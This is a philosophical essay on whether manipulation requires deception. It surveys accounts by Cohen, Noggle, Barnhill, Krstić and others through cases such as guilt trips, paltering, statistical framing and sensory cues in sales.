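Many manipulators hide their intentions, but Cohen argues that even they are not always deceivers. A customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper what a purchase is for keeps the shopkeeper in the dark but does not deceive anyone. Carson holds that withholding information can be deception when someone is expected or obliged to provide it, but Cohen thinks this exception does not usually cover intentions.

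Cohen starts from the common view that one can deceive people only where they are entitled to expect the truth. Philosophers disagree about how far this entitlement extends. Some limit it to what a speaker asserts, while others include what the speaker implies or even conveys by gesture. Cohen argues that it does not normally extend to the speaker's intentions. If it did, we would all have some moral obligation to reveal our inner lives to anyone we talked to, which would violate our privacy and dignity.

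This argument assumes that deception is always at least somewhat wrong. Someone can agree with Cohen about privacy and still believe that friends planning a surprise party deceive the guest of honour, though innocently. The argument also applies better to silence than to pretence. I may be entitled to keep my reasons to myself, but if I deliberately try to make you believe I have different ones, I am doing more than keeping quiet.

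Gorin has suggested a narrower rule, which Klenk quotes, that people who deal with one another should not hide intentions that are relevant to the other person's intentions or interests. The customer can then keep quiet, because the shopkeeper has no stake in what happens to the purchase, but Iago may not hide his intentions, because Othello has a great deal at stake in them. The rule doesn't require anyone to disclose everything, so it removes most of Cohen's worry about privacy.

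Cohen also wants to show that manipulators can cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone. In one of his examples, Paul works on Mary's emotions to make her like him, and she forms some false beliefs as a side effect. Paul has manipulated Mary, but on the traditional analysis he has not deceived her, because he did not intend her to have those beliefs.

In a case called "Stroke", Cohen combines a hidden intention with a false belief. Isaac has recovered quite well from a stroke, but a minor disability still makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that he used to take great pride in his carpentry. She also knows that he has a soft spot for her. She knocks on his door, tells him that she really needs a new shelf, and starts to say what she remembers about him, but Isaac interrupts to suggest that they take measurements. Nicole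 gives up buying a shelf from her favourite shop, happy to have found a way to strengthen his sense of self-worth.

Cohen believes Nicole manipulated Isaac by playing on his pride, his fondness for her and perhaps his wish to rescue a woman in need. Isaac assumed she had come for help, when she had actually come to help him. But what she told him was true, and neighbours do not normally expect each other to announce their kind motives. Cohen therefore denies that she deceived him. He thinks saying that she did would even be dangerous, because a norm of announcing such motives would make it much harder to help people without hurting their self-respect.

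Whether "Stroke" works as a counterexample depends on the definition of deception. By Cohen's own description, Nicole intentionally gave Isaac a false belief about her intention, which is deception on the traditional analysis, however kind her motive. Isaac would probably not have felt any more useful if he had realised that Nicole was doing him a favour, so her plan depended on his false belief, whereas in Mary's case the false belief was a side effect. Cohen can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that it isn't deception unless Isaac was entitled to know her motive.

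Someone could instead deny that Isaac was mistaken. Nicole did need a shelf, and she did want him to make it. If she also wanted to boost his confidence, then Isaac was right about one of her intentions and unaware of the other. She hid an intention from him without deceiving him, even on the traditional analysis. But it is then less clear that she manipulated him, since she may only have asked a neighbour for something that suited them both. "Off the Wagon" has neither problem, because the rival hides nothing and his colleague is not mistaken about anything the rival is doing.

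### Settling for deniability or covertness

Other accounts hold that manipulation involves concealment but not necessarily a false belief. Whitfield requires that the manipulator try to move people away from what the manipulator takes to be their will, using methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. According to Noggle, Whitfield sometimes falls back on requiring only "plausible deniability".

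Whitfield developed this account for politics, where deniability is often important. His opening examples include a lobbying group whose marketing material closely resembles utility bills, and a campaign operative who goes undercover to bait an opponent into corruption on tape. But the account also fits the mother's guilt trip. She can say she was only telling her daughter how she felt. The daughter may not believe this, but she can't prove otherwise, and if she objects she may look heartless. Deniability can therefore help a tactic work on someone who is not fooled by it, which gives Whitfield's account an advantage over those that rely on deception.

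Plenty of manipulators seem not to need deniability. Teenagers who pressure a friend to smoke, for example, don't try to deny that they want the friend to do it. Noggle asks how plausible a denial has to be, and to whom. He also doubts that our judgement of the Daisy advertisement should depend on whether its makers could deny trying to influence votes.

Whitfield could answer that the makers hid a more specific intention, such as making people more afraid of Goldwater than the facts justified. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why deniability should be part of the definition of manipulation. Noggle points out that people have reason to hide anything others would object to, including car theft, but hiding the theft isn't what makes it theft.

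Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Klenk explains that this approach is appealing because persuasion and coercion are both open, so covertness would distinguish manipulation from each.

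Covertness can also explain why some influences are manipulative even though they involve no falsehood. Cohen describes research on people who ask to use a photocopier ahead of someone else. They are more likely to succeed if they give a reason, such as being in a rush. Saying "because I have to make some copies" works just as well, although it is hardly a reason to let someone go first. The statement is true, and the other person knows what the speaker wants, but presumably doesn't notice the effect of hearing something that merely sounds like a reason. Cohen considers this manipulation without deception, and Susser and colleagues can explain that it is manipulative because this effect is hidden.

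Klenk argues that hidden influence still involves deception in a broad sense, because the target has either a false belief or no belief about the manipulator's aims or methods. On the traditional analysis, however, someone who merely lacks a belief is not deceived. Klenk's broad sense, like Goodin's, makes the deception criterion easier to defend but less informative.

Open cases are a serious problem for the view that manipulation must be covert. Susser and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, manipulators succeed only if the target is unaware of what they are doing. Suppose a mother tries the same guilt trip on two daughters. One recognises it, the other doesn't, and both give in. On this account, the mother has manipulated only the daughter who didn't notice, although she said the same words to both, for the same reason and with the same result.

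Susser and colleagues could try to include the observant daughter by saying that something remained hidden from her, such as exactly how guilt was affecting her decision. But people rarely know exactly how anything, including a good argument, affects their decisions. If such ignorance were enough to make an influence covert, almost all influence would be covert.

The table shows which cases meet the main condition of each account.

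| Case | The real intention is hidden | The intention is deniable | The influence is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guilt trip that the daughter sees through | Yes, if her mother is pretending | Yes | No |
| The request at the photocopier | No | No | Yes |
| Nicole's request for a shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child nagging for ice cream | No | No | No |
| The rival openly offering drinks | No | No | No |

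None of these conditions covers the child or the rival. Some writers make more modest claims that leave room for both. Klenk notes that Marcia Baron says only that manipulation typically works best when hidden. Alan Strudler describes manipulation as changing people's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling this "sufficient even though not exhaustive". Rudinow's final definition covers influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, so the rival who exploits an addiction can count as a manipulator without deceiving anyone. Klenk nevertheless lists Rudinow among those who think that manipulation is hidden, because Rudinow called it more mysterious than persuasion or coercion.

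### Denying that open pressure is manipulation

A defender of the deception criterion can still deny that the child and the rival are manipulators. Ware denied it of the "cunning child", and Bělohrad's remark about a kind of influence with no fitting name suggests a similar view. This is not far-fetched for nagging, since some people would simply call the child annoying.

Deception is harder to find in guilt trips and peer pressure, which people routinely call manipulation. Cohen points out that we often describe manipulation as pushing someone's buttons, and that people often know when someone is pushing theirs. He regards these transparent cases as paradigms of manipulation, so a definition that excludes them would miss some of the clearest examples.

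A definition can depart from ordinary usage if there is a good reason. Noggle thinks that covert manipulation is probably more harmful than open manipulation, other things being equal, partly because it is harder to resist or guard against. Someone writing a law might reasonably regulate only the covert kind and reserve the word "manipulation" for it. But then "manipulation requires deception" would express only a choice about how to use the word, and people who use it more broadly would not have to accept the claim.

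This option also separates cases that seem closely related. Imagine a second rival who pretends to be the recovering alcoholic's friend and keeps inviting her to bars, hoping that she will relapse. Everyone would call this manipulation. His false friendship adds a betrayal, which is a good reason to think worse of him, and it may make her less careful. But it seems odd to say that he manipulates her and the open rival does not, when both exploit the same craving for the same purpose and with the same result.

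Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is partly coercion and partly deception, which would keep deception in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can easily imagine peer pressure without any false beliefs, and misdirection without any pressure. Several philosophers have therefore followed Rudinow in defining manipulation as either deception or pressure. This fits the cases much better, but it doesn't explain why we use a single word for both.

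Cohen came to suspect that no definition would work. According to the encyclopedia, in the rest of his 2025 book he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, so an influence belongs to it by resembling clear examples, more or less closely. Concealment, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and getting inside the target's head are among the features that strengthen the resemblance. On this view, deception can make an influence more clearly manipulative, but the rival who hides nothing can also be a manipulator.

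## Misleading people with true statements

The rival who openly offers drinks to a recovering alcoholic gives her no false beliefs, so the offer isn't deception on any definition. The definition matters much more when someone causes a false belief without saying anything false. Salespeople, advertisers and doctors sometimes do this, and philosophers disagree about whether it is deception.

The traditional definition counts any way of intentionally causing a false belief as deception. Cohen defends a narrower definition, on which the deceiver has to convince someone of a falsehood. The deceiver must communicate something false, and the other person must treat it as the reason for the false belief. Cohen would say that someone who causes a false belief in any other way may be manipulating, but isn't deceiving.

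### True remarks and omissions

When John asked Mary whether she had seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, she answered truthfully that he had been ill for two weeks. Mary's answer counts the same way under both definitions. For Cohen, a literally true remark still communicates a falsehood if competent listeners would normally take it to mean something false, and John would naturally take Mary's answer as a no. Cohen rejects the idea, which he associates with Augustine and Kant, that listeners are themselves responsible for the false conclusions they draw from true statements. He thinks the rules for working out what a speaker implies are as much a part of language as the rules for what a speaker asserts.

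Psychologists use the word "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (2017), by Todd Rogers and colleagues, reports two pilot studies and six experiments on its use in negotiation. In one of the paper's examples, a negotiator expects a company's sales to be flat next year and hides this by saying, truthfully, that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years.

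Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common, and that many negotiators preferred it to lying outright. Palterers were likely to do better than people who told the truth, but they made deadlock more likely and risked their reputations. Palterers judged the tactic by the truth of their statements, while the people they had misled judged it by the false impression it created. Those who had been misled thought paltering was especially unethical in reply to a direct question. This fits Cohen's treatment of Mary, because a direct question makes it clearer what an evasive answer implies.

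Omissions are harder to classify, since someone who leaves a fact out may not be communicating anything. Cohen says that a house seller who conceals a defect would deceive the buyer. On his definition, this is true only if the concealment communicates a falsehood, such as that the house is sound. It plausibly does if buyers are entitled to expect sellers to mention serious defects. Carson thinks this kind of expectation can turn withholding information into deception. Without it, a seller who says nothing may only be keeping the buyer in the dark. But Carson's version of the wide definition also covers intentionally causing someone to *persist* in a false belief, so a seller who hides a crack in the wall from a buyer who already assumes the house is sound could count as a deceiver.

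Every description leaves something out, so selecting facts can't always be deceptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. One might worry that choosing to present this information is manipulative, but it doesn't deceive shoppers on either definition if they learn only truths about the food and draw no false conclusions.

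### Ninety per cent survive, ten per cent do not

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who misleads a patient with a statistic. In this case, "Futile Treatment", Ms. Jackson is ninety and probably has no more than six months to live. She insists on treatment for a curable ailment that does not threaten her life. Dr. Rasmussin thinks that this expensive and scarce treatment should go to a patient who would live long enough to benefit from it. He does not intend to give it to Ms. Jackson, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do. She decides that it is too risky and turns it down.

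The two statistics are equivalent, but people often respond to them differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of living for five years, but some patients would die during or soon after the operation. Eighteen per cent of participants chose radiation when told how many patients lived, compared with 44 per cent when the same figures were presented as deaths. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients.

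Gorin finds it plausible that Dr. Rasmussin manipulated Ms. Jackson. The doctor took advantage of a bias she already had, without frightening or confusing her. It is less clear whether he also deceived her. She has no false belief about how many patients die. One could say that she falsely believes the treatment is too risky, since she wants every chance of better health and would have kept demanding it if she had heard the other figure. If Dr. Rasmussin intended her to form that belief and knew it was mistaken by her own standards, he deceived her in the wide sense. Cohen would disagree, because the doctor told her the truth about the risk.

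But Ms. Jackson also falsely believes that she turned the treatment down, when Dr. Rasmussin was never going to provide it. (Gorin puts "refuse" in quotation marks.) Dr. Rasmussin implied that she had a choice by discussing the risks with her as if the decision were hers, so this looks like deception even on Cohen's definition. To test the framing effect alone, we need to change the case so that the doctor would reluctantly provide the treatment if she still wanted it.

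Gorin mentions another use of framing that is a harder case for the deception criterion. A severely depressed patient finds it difficult to choose what she would think best on reflection, and her doctor frames the information so that she does choose it. If the frame only offsets the effect of her depression, leaving her with an accurate view of her options, then the doctor has caused no false belief and hasn't deceived her on either definition. Gorin still regards this as manipulation. Others may think the doctor was just explaining things well, but they can't make that objection by pointing to a deception.

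Cohen's own example of framing involves two nearby shops that charge the same prices. One has a sign saying that customers who pay by credit card must pay a 3 per cent surcharge. The other describes the difference as a discount for cash, and its shopkeeper correctly expects most people to conclude that this shop is cheaper. Cohen argues that if the second shopkeeper convinced people of a falsehood, the first must have done so too, since both gave equivalent information. He adds that if nearly everyone pays by card, "cash discount" is the most natural description.

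This argument doesn't work against the wide definition, which depends on what speakers intend and achieve as well as what they say. Two people can say the same thing when only one of them is deceiving someone. For example, Valentino's doctor could have told a colleague that Valentino had mononucleosis without deceiving anybody.

Cohen also discusses people who mislead by giving too much information. For example, a doctor seeking a patient's consent might disclose so many accurate details that the patient misunderstands the treatment. Cohen thinks it defies common sense to say that someone deceives by telling the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Goodin evidently thought otherwise, since he included information overload among the political tricks he described.

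### Blue pills and the smell of pine

In the cases furthest from lying, nobody has to make a statement. In one of Cohen's examples, a company sells blue tranquillisers, knowing that people associate blue with calm, and buyers overestimate them. In another, a homeowner wants to sell for more than the market price and has read that certain smells affect buyers. The homeowner makes the house smell of fresh pine, and potential buyers overestimate its value.

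Cohen's definition covers some wordless influence. The householder who packs a bag to fool a thief communicates the false proposition "I am going away", because people normally take packing a bag to mean that. By contrast, Cohen thinks that a blue pill does not even implicitly express the proposition "this is stronger than the orange one", and that the smell of pine expresses no proposition about the price of a house.

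Whether a colour expresses a proposition depends on the conventions around it. For example, manufacturers colour warfarin tablets by strength, so someone who dyed a weak tablet the colour of a strong one would be communicating a falsehood. And if the homeowner used the scent to cover the smell of damp, the homeowner would be concealing a defect. Cohen's examples avoid these complications. He points out that the buyer can keep the house smelling of pine after moving in, and so gets what was on show.

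The blue pill example has a different problem, which is that the buyers' belief may be true. Cohen takes the association between blue and calm from a 1996 research review by Anton de Craen and colleagues, who also found that a drug's colour seems to influence how well it works. If the pills calm people better because they are blue, the company has neither deceived the buyers nor caused a false belief. For the example to work, we have to assume that the colour affects only what people expect.

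One might also doubt that colours and scents work by changing beliefs. Perhaps the smell of pine just makes people want the house more. Cohen replies that his argument requires only that such influences sometimes produce beliefs, and he cites psychological research suggesting that they do. In advertising, he says, pairing accurate information with a pleasant tune can make people like the product and then form unfounded beliefs that fit that liking.

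But the cases in which no belief changes are better evidence against the deception criterion. If the tune only makes people like a product more, it creates no false belief, so even someone who accepts the wide definition can't call it deception. Many people would say, though, that such a mild influence isn't manipulation either.

### Bad information and bad judgement

Cohen's classification rests on a distinction between two ways of making someone's judgement go wrong. A deceiver interferes with what Cohen calls the *content* of judgement by supplying false information. The victim may reason well, as John did from what Mary told him, and reach a false conclusion only because the information was bad. A misleading manipulator interferes with the *form* of judgement by making the victim reason badly about information that may be entirely accurate, as the shoppers who preferred the cash discount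 did with the information on the sign.

The table shows how the two definitions classify the cases, assuming that each influence works as intended.

| Case | What the person communicates | Wide definition | Cohen's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's answer about Valentino | A truth that implies a falsehood | Deception | Deception |
| A seller who conceals a defect that buyers expect to hear about | By implication, that the house is sound | Deception | Deception |
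| The 10 per cent figure, if the treatment is available | A truth | Deception, if the doctor means her to misjudge the risk | Not deception |
| The cash discount | A truth | Deception | Not deception |
| Blue pills and the smell of pine | No proposition | Deception, if the false belief is intended | Not deception |
| Framing that helps the depressed patient | A truth | Not deception | Not deception |

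Cohen reasonably objects that the wide definition ignores how the false belief comes about. If someone implanted a false belief by stimulating your brain, it would be odd to say that they had deceived you. A defender of the wide definition could require that the victim's own judgement play some part. This would exclude brain stimulation but still include the pills, the scent and the cash discount, since buyers use their judgement in those cases.

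Cohen's definition also has odd consequences. Suppose a timid employee lies to his manager that the head of the company has personally given him the afternoon off. The manager finds this absurd, but she believes him, as he planned, because she thinks he would never dare to invent such a thing. Cohen discusses a case with this structure and calls it manipulation, not deception, because the victim is misled by her misjudgement of the speaker's boldness and not by the falsehood itself. This is hard to accept, since the employee told a lie in order to be believed, and the manager believed it. Her reasoning wasn't obviously bad either, because a person's timidity is some evidence of what he would dare to say.

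Someone who has lived through a wildly improbable series of events might describe them exactly, intending that nobody will believe it. Almost as surprisingly, Cohen says that most cases like this are not deception, because an exact report is normally the opposite of deception. But on the wide definition, a speaker who uses the truth to make people believe that the events never happened has deceived them.

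### Krstić's defence of the wide definition

Vladimir Krstić's 2024 article *Manipulation, Deception, the Victim's Reasoning and Her Evidence*, as summarised on PhilPeople, rejects the argument from form and content. In the strongest version of this argument, behaviour that compromises the victim's reasoning is manipulative but not deceptive, while behaviour that exposes the victim to misleading evidence, which then justifies a false belief, is deceptive but not manipulative. Krstić notes that philosophers have repeatedly used the argument against the traditional analysis. He thinks the traditional analysis agrees with our most basic intuitions about deception, so we would need a good reason to give it up.

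In their 2019 paper, Krstić and Saville had already argued against the distinction. They claimed that people can deceive someone who is uncertain without adding any false premise to that person's reasoning, and that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it.

Phone fraud also shows why a strict division between deception and manipulation is implausible. A caller says that thieves are emptying your bank account and that you have one minute to move the money. The caller has given you false information and made you too frightened to think clearly. This was both deception and manipulation, so it seems pointless to ask which it really was. Cohen can accept this, since he thinks the two overlap. But he still needs the distinction to show that someone who interferes *only* with the form of judgement isn't deceiving, and the traditional analysis gives us no reason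 to agree.

Some philosophers have looked for a definition between the two. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, accepts that some manipulators intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving, and argues that this is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he thinks Cohen's definition excludes clear instances of deception, and offers one based on evidence instead. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, also refers to evidence, saying that deceivers cause a false belief through a communicative act that provides what they believe to be fake or insufficient evidence. Mary's remark about Valentino's illness fits this description well, because it was true but not enough to show that she hadn't seen him. The blue pills are harder to place because, although colour is insufficient evidence of strength, it isn't obvious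 that choosing a colour is a communicative act.

### Whether the difference matters morally

Cohen wants to separate deception from misleading manipulation partly because he thinks deception is morally worse. People have a negative duty not to communicate falsehoods. Making sure that others reason well about what we communicate would be a positive duty, and he thinks positive duties are weaker, if they exist at all. He adds that avoiding all such influence would be impossible. A pill must have some colour, and if the company had to explain the colour's possible effects, it would also have to explain those of the pill's size, brand name, packaging and leaflet wording. A full disclosure would be comically long and confusing.

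This is a good reason not to require companies to correct every bias that their products might trigger. It is a weaker defence of a company that chooses a colour *because* it will give people a false belief. Avoiding that only requires the company not to try to mislead people, which looks like a negative duty rather than a duty to help them reason better.

Fallis makes a related objection. If Cohen were right, much of the misleading material on the internet would be morally better than old-fashioned deception, which Fallis finds counterintuitive. His own definition also separates deception from other manipulation, but he says it doesn't support the claim that deception is worse than other manipulation.

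### Misleading without meaning to

The wide definition requires an intention to cause a false belief, but Krstić (2024) argues in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* that people engage in deception if and only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, whether or not they intend it to. The idea comes from biology. Low-ranking male Kitui monkeys sometimes give a leopard alarm when a new male tries to join the group, and the other monkeys flee into the trees. This is deception, but a monkey that gives the same alarm because it mistakes a bush for a leopard is only making an error.

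On this view, a behaviour's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread or persist. A company might have kept its tranquillisers blue because misled buyers bought more of them, and since forgotten the reason. The colour could still have the function of misleading, even though nobody at the company now intends to mislead anyone. This definition is also wider than the traditional one because Krstić counts making someone's confidence in a claim less accurate as misleading, even if the person never fully believes anything false.

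True statements can have large effects whether or not anyone intends to mislead. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how vaccine-related links on Facebook affected people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They measured the effects of such content in experiments with 18,725 participants, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links that American users saw in early 2021. They combined these predictions with each link's view count.

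Misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view, but few people saw it. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines had an estimated total effect 46 times as large, reducing the intention to get vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged misinformation. The most viewed of these links was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. Its headline was accurate and said that the authorities were investigating the cause. The story received nearly 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined.

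These figures do not measure deception. Some of the unflagged links may have contained falsehoods that fact-checkers missed, and the experiments measured people's intentions, not their beliefs. Jennifer Saul, whom *Beyond Belief* quotes, holds that people are misled only if they end up with a false belief. Some readers of the *Tribune* story probably concluded that the vaccine had killed the doctor or was much more dangerous than it was, but others may just have become nervous.

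On the wide definition, the newspaper deceived its readers only if its journalists intended them to believe something false, and the journalists may have just wanted to report a striking death. On Krstić's functional account, such headlines could be deceptive without anyone intending it if newspapers keep publishing them because misled readers are more likely to click, but not if readers click merely because they are curious.

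## Falling short of rational standards

A headline can make readers nervous without making them believe anything false, and a pleasant smell can make people want a house without changing their estimate of its value. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires deception has to find a false belief in such cases to count them as manipulation. Noggle (1996) treats false belief as only one of the faults a manipulator can cause in someone's mind, along with unwarranted fears and cravings that override the person's judgement.

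Noggle began with eight examples. A swindler poses as a police officer to get a woman's life savings. A charity doesn't mention how much of its donors' money goes to salaries and other overhead. An advertiser suggests, without lying, that a car will make its owner young and sexy. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. Iago feeds Othello misleading evidence and, in a separate example, works him into a rage. A man sulks until his friend gives in. In the last example, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped toward the door.

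Only four of these work by deception, on Noggle's own sorting. He wanted to know what the other four have in common with them.

### Three levers

Noggle compares manipulation to adjusting another person's psychological levers. The three main levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has settings that rational people aim for. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's levers away from those settings, or further away than they already are.

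Beliefs ought to be true, and people ought to attend only to the true beliefs that are relevant to the matter at hand. The swindler violates the ideal of truth, and the charity violates the ideal of relevance by keeping an important fact out of the donors' deliberations. The ideal of relevance also explains how someone can manipulate with true and even welcome information. In one of Noggle's footnotes, a chemist and a rival are competing for the affection of a third person, who finds it annoying when the chemist talks shop at dinner. The rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that the chemist will talk about it all evening. The chemist may be grateful, but the rival meant to distract him from what she herself thought mattered at that dinner.

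Desires ought to follow a person's own judgement of what there is most reason to do. Acting against that judgement is called akrasia, and to tempt someone is to try to make them act that way. Satan only needs to make Christ want the bread more than he wants to do what he thinks best, without convincing him that breaking the fast is a good idea. Skinner's students gave him a desire to move toward the door without giving him a reason to go there. Noggle notes that this assumes they really conditioned him. If Skinner had instead come to think that he lectured better near the door, his desire would have matched his judgement.

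The ideals for emotions are more complicated. An emotion ought to rest on true beliefs, which Othello's jealousy does not, and it ought to suit the situation. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some regret would be appropriate, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her. Peter's anger would be inappropriate even if he had all the facts right.

Finally, emotions ought to draw attention to what is important, an idea that Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Noggle uses it to explain sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so she learns nothing new from his sulking. He is trying to use her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should when the choice is hers.

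On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that works on belief. It follows that every lie is manipulative, including the grumpy man's "No clue!", though several philosophers deny this. The account also covers the cases of open manipulation that were a problem for the deception criterion. The rival who offers drinks to a recovering alcoholic is doing what Satan did. The mother who makes her daughter feel guilty about a trivial decision is also manipulating her, if the mother thinks the guilt is undeserved.

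### The same tactic in the other direction

Noggle thinks that almost any manipulative technique can be used innocently, so he does not offer a list of them. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. A psychologist might use conditioning to make a patient's desires match what the patient already thinks best. He calls this "non-rational counselling". It uses the manipulator's methods, but the influencer is trying to move the person toward the ideal.

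Two of Barnhill's cases show why this view is attractive. A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house, knowing the smell will make visitors more inclined to buy. A bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window to draw in passersby. Barnhill thinks only the homeowner manipulates anyone. The smell of cookies is a good reason to want cookies, but the smell of a house on one afternoon is a poor reason to want the house. It was hard to say whether the smell of Cohen's pine-scented house expressed a proposition or caused a false belief. On Noggle's account we don't need to know, since the buyers' motivation is faulty either way.

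### Whose standard counts

Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or just annoyance, and no formula determines which facts are relevant to a decision. Someone's view of the ideal has to settle such questions, and Noggle chose the influencer's. On his account, I act manipulatively if I try to move you away from what *I* think is ideal for you.

He had two reasons. First, lying works this way, since a person who asserts what she believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. Second, forbidding manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell whether they are manipulating someone. They know their own view of what would be ideal for another person, but they may be wrong about the other person's view or about the truth.

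Claudia Mills made the same choice in her 1995 article "Politics and Manipulation". Her manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. In a line that Cohen quotes, she wrote that such a person is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Noggle acknowledged a large debt to Mills, but he objected that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Skinner's students, for example, got him into the hallway without using arguments. Barnhill makes a similar objection, using the example of the homeowner's cookies.

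The influencer's standard awkwardly implies that sincere people do not manipulate, and Noggle accepts this. A racist who stirs up racial fears because he thinks they are justified isn't trying to lead anyone astray as he sees it, so he isn't acting manipulatively, whereas a cynic who stirs up the same fears without sharing them is acting manipulatively. Noggle adds that the sincere racist might be the worse of the two, because he actually holds those views.

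The philosopher Gillian Brock offered Noggle a less extreme counterexample, in which an advertiser uses non-rational persuasion and sincerely believes in the message. Noggle replied that this advertiser doesn't manipulate, just as an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie. The comparison seems to support his view less than he thought, because listeners can examine and reject the flat-earther's claim. An advertiser who surrounds a car with beautiful people may not make any claim, and his sincerity doesn't help viewers resist the images.

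Sincere guilt trips are a problem too. Janice's father really believed that she ought to feel guilty about her trip to New York, so by his own standard he was helping her to feel what she should. In Barnhill's draft, Janice is going to Brazil instead, her father's real objection is the cost, and he thinks the guilt he causes is excessive. That father does count as a manipulator, even though Janice might hear exactly the same words from either one.

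Noggle admits that manipulators are difficult to identify in practice. To find out whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that we should encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of setting up a system to punish manipulation.

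Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, makes the sincere cases harder to accept. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks she should ideally fear his own group and obey without thinking. He also imagines Egon, who believes other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve Egon's interests. By his own standard, Egon can never lead anyone astray, whatever he does to get his way. Yet he treats people as instruments, which is what Noggle said manipulators do.

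Noggle could reply that influencers get to judge what is true, relevant or fitting, but not whether truth matters. If Egon lies, he is still trying to make someone believe what he thinks is false, even though he thinks the lie is good for them. This reply doesn't work as well for the principal, because there is no similarly plain test for whether an emotion is fitting. Werner thinks the account must require influencers to make some effort to see things from the other person's position. He argues that it cannot do this if it leaves out whether the influencers' beliefs about that person's ideal are valid.

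Under the target's own standard, the principal would count as a manipulator, assuming the student does not share his view of her place. But some other manipulators would not. Suppose a cult has taught its members that they ought to feel guilty whenever the leader is displeased. When he sulks to make them feel guilty, he moves them toward their own ideal.

Jason Hanna defended an objective standard in a 2015 article. He suggested that manipulation, or at least one type of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. On this view, the racist manipulates his audience whatever he believes, and so does the sincere advertiser if the images make people deliberate worse. The view has the drawback that Noggle wanted to avoid. A mother who mistakenly thinks some berries are poisonous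 and frightens her child away from them with a lurid story would be manipulating the child without knowing it.

Ordinary arguments about manipulation often seem to use an objective standard. Barnhill observes that people who disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative are disagreeing about how sad it ought to make its viewers. They don't usually ask how sad the director thought viewers should be. But we also excuse people who meant well, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill later suggested that we use the word inconsistently on this point.

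Some of the conflict goes away if we separate acting manipulatively from being manipulated. Noggle was defining the first, and it makes sense to judge what someone is trying to do by that person's own beliefs. The effect on the audience is a separate matter, since the racist's listeners may have been led just as far astray as the cynic's, and they have the same complaint about the state they are left in.

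### Barnhill's amendment about self-interest

Barnhill thinks that Noggle's account is nearly right but counts too much as manipulation. In her main counterexample, an invented scene, George W. Bush is unsure about invading Iraq until his adviser Karl Rove persuades him by saying that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected. Invading a country for that reason is far too self-interested, and Barnhill stipulates that Rove recognises the ideals Bush is violating. Rove has therefore moved Bush away from what Rove himself considers ideal. Yet to Barnhill this looks like information and advice, not manipulation. The guilt trip is the reverse case, in which the father gives Janice too much guilt and weakens her self-interested motives.

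Barnhill thinks manipulation can be good for its target. In another of her cases, a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient into taking his heart medicine by flirting with him. So Barnhill asks whether people who fall short *in that way* typically benefit from it, rather than whether the particular target does. People typically benefit from excessive self-interest but not from excessive guilt.

She also allows for unusual circumstances. Suppose Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent, and provokes Bush's coldly competitive streak because he knows it will put voters off. That streak may normally help a politician, but here it is a liability, and Barnhill thinks Rove is manipulating Bush by exploiting it.

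In her published definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, manipulation is "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that the person falls short of the ideals for those attitudes, in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest or likely not to be in the present context. The word "directly" excludes acts like secretly drugging someone to make them agreeable. The draft specified the manipulator's ideals, but the published definition doesn't specify whose ideals they are.

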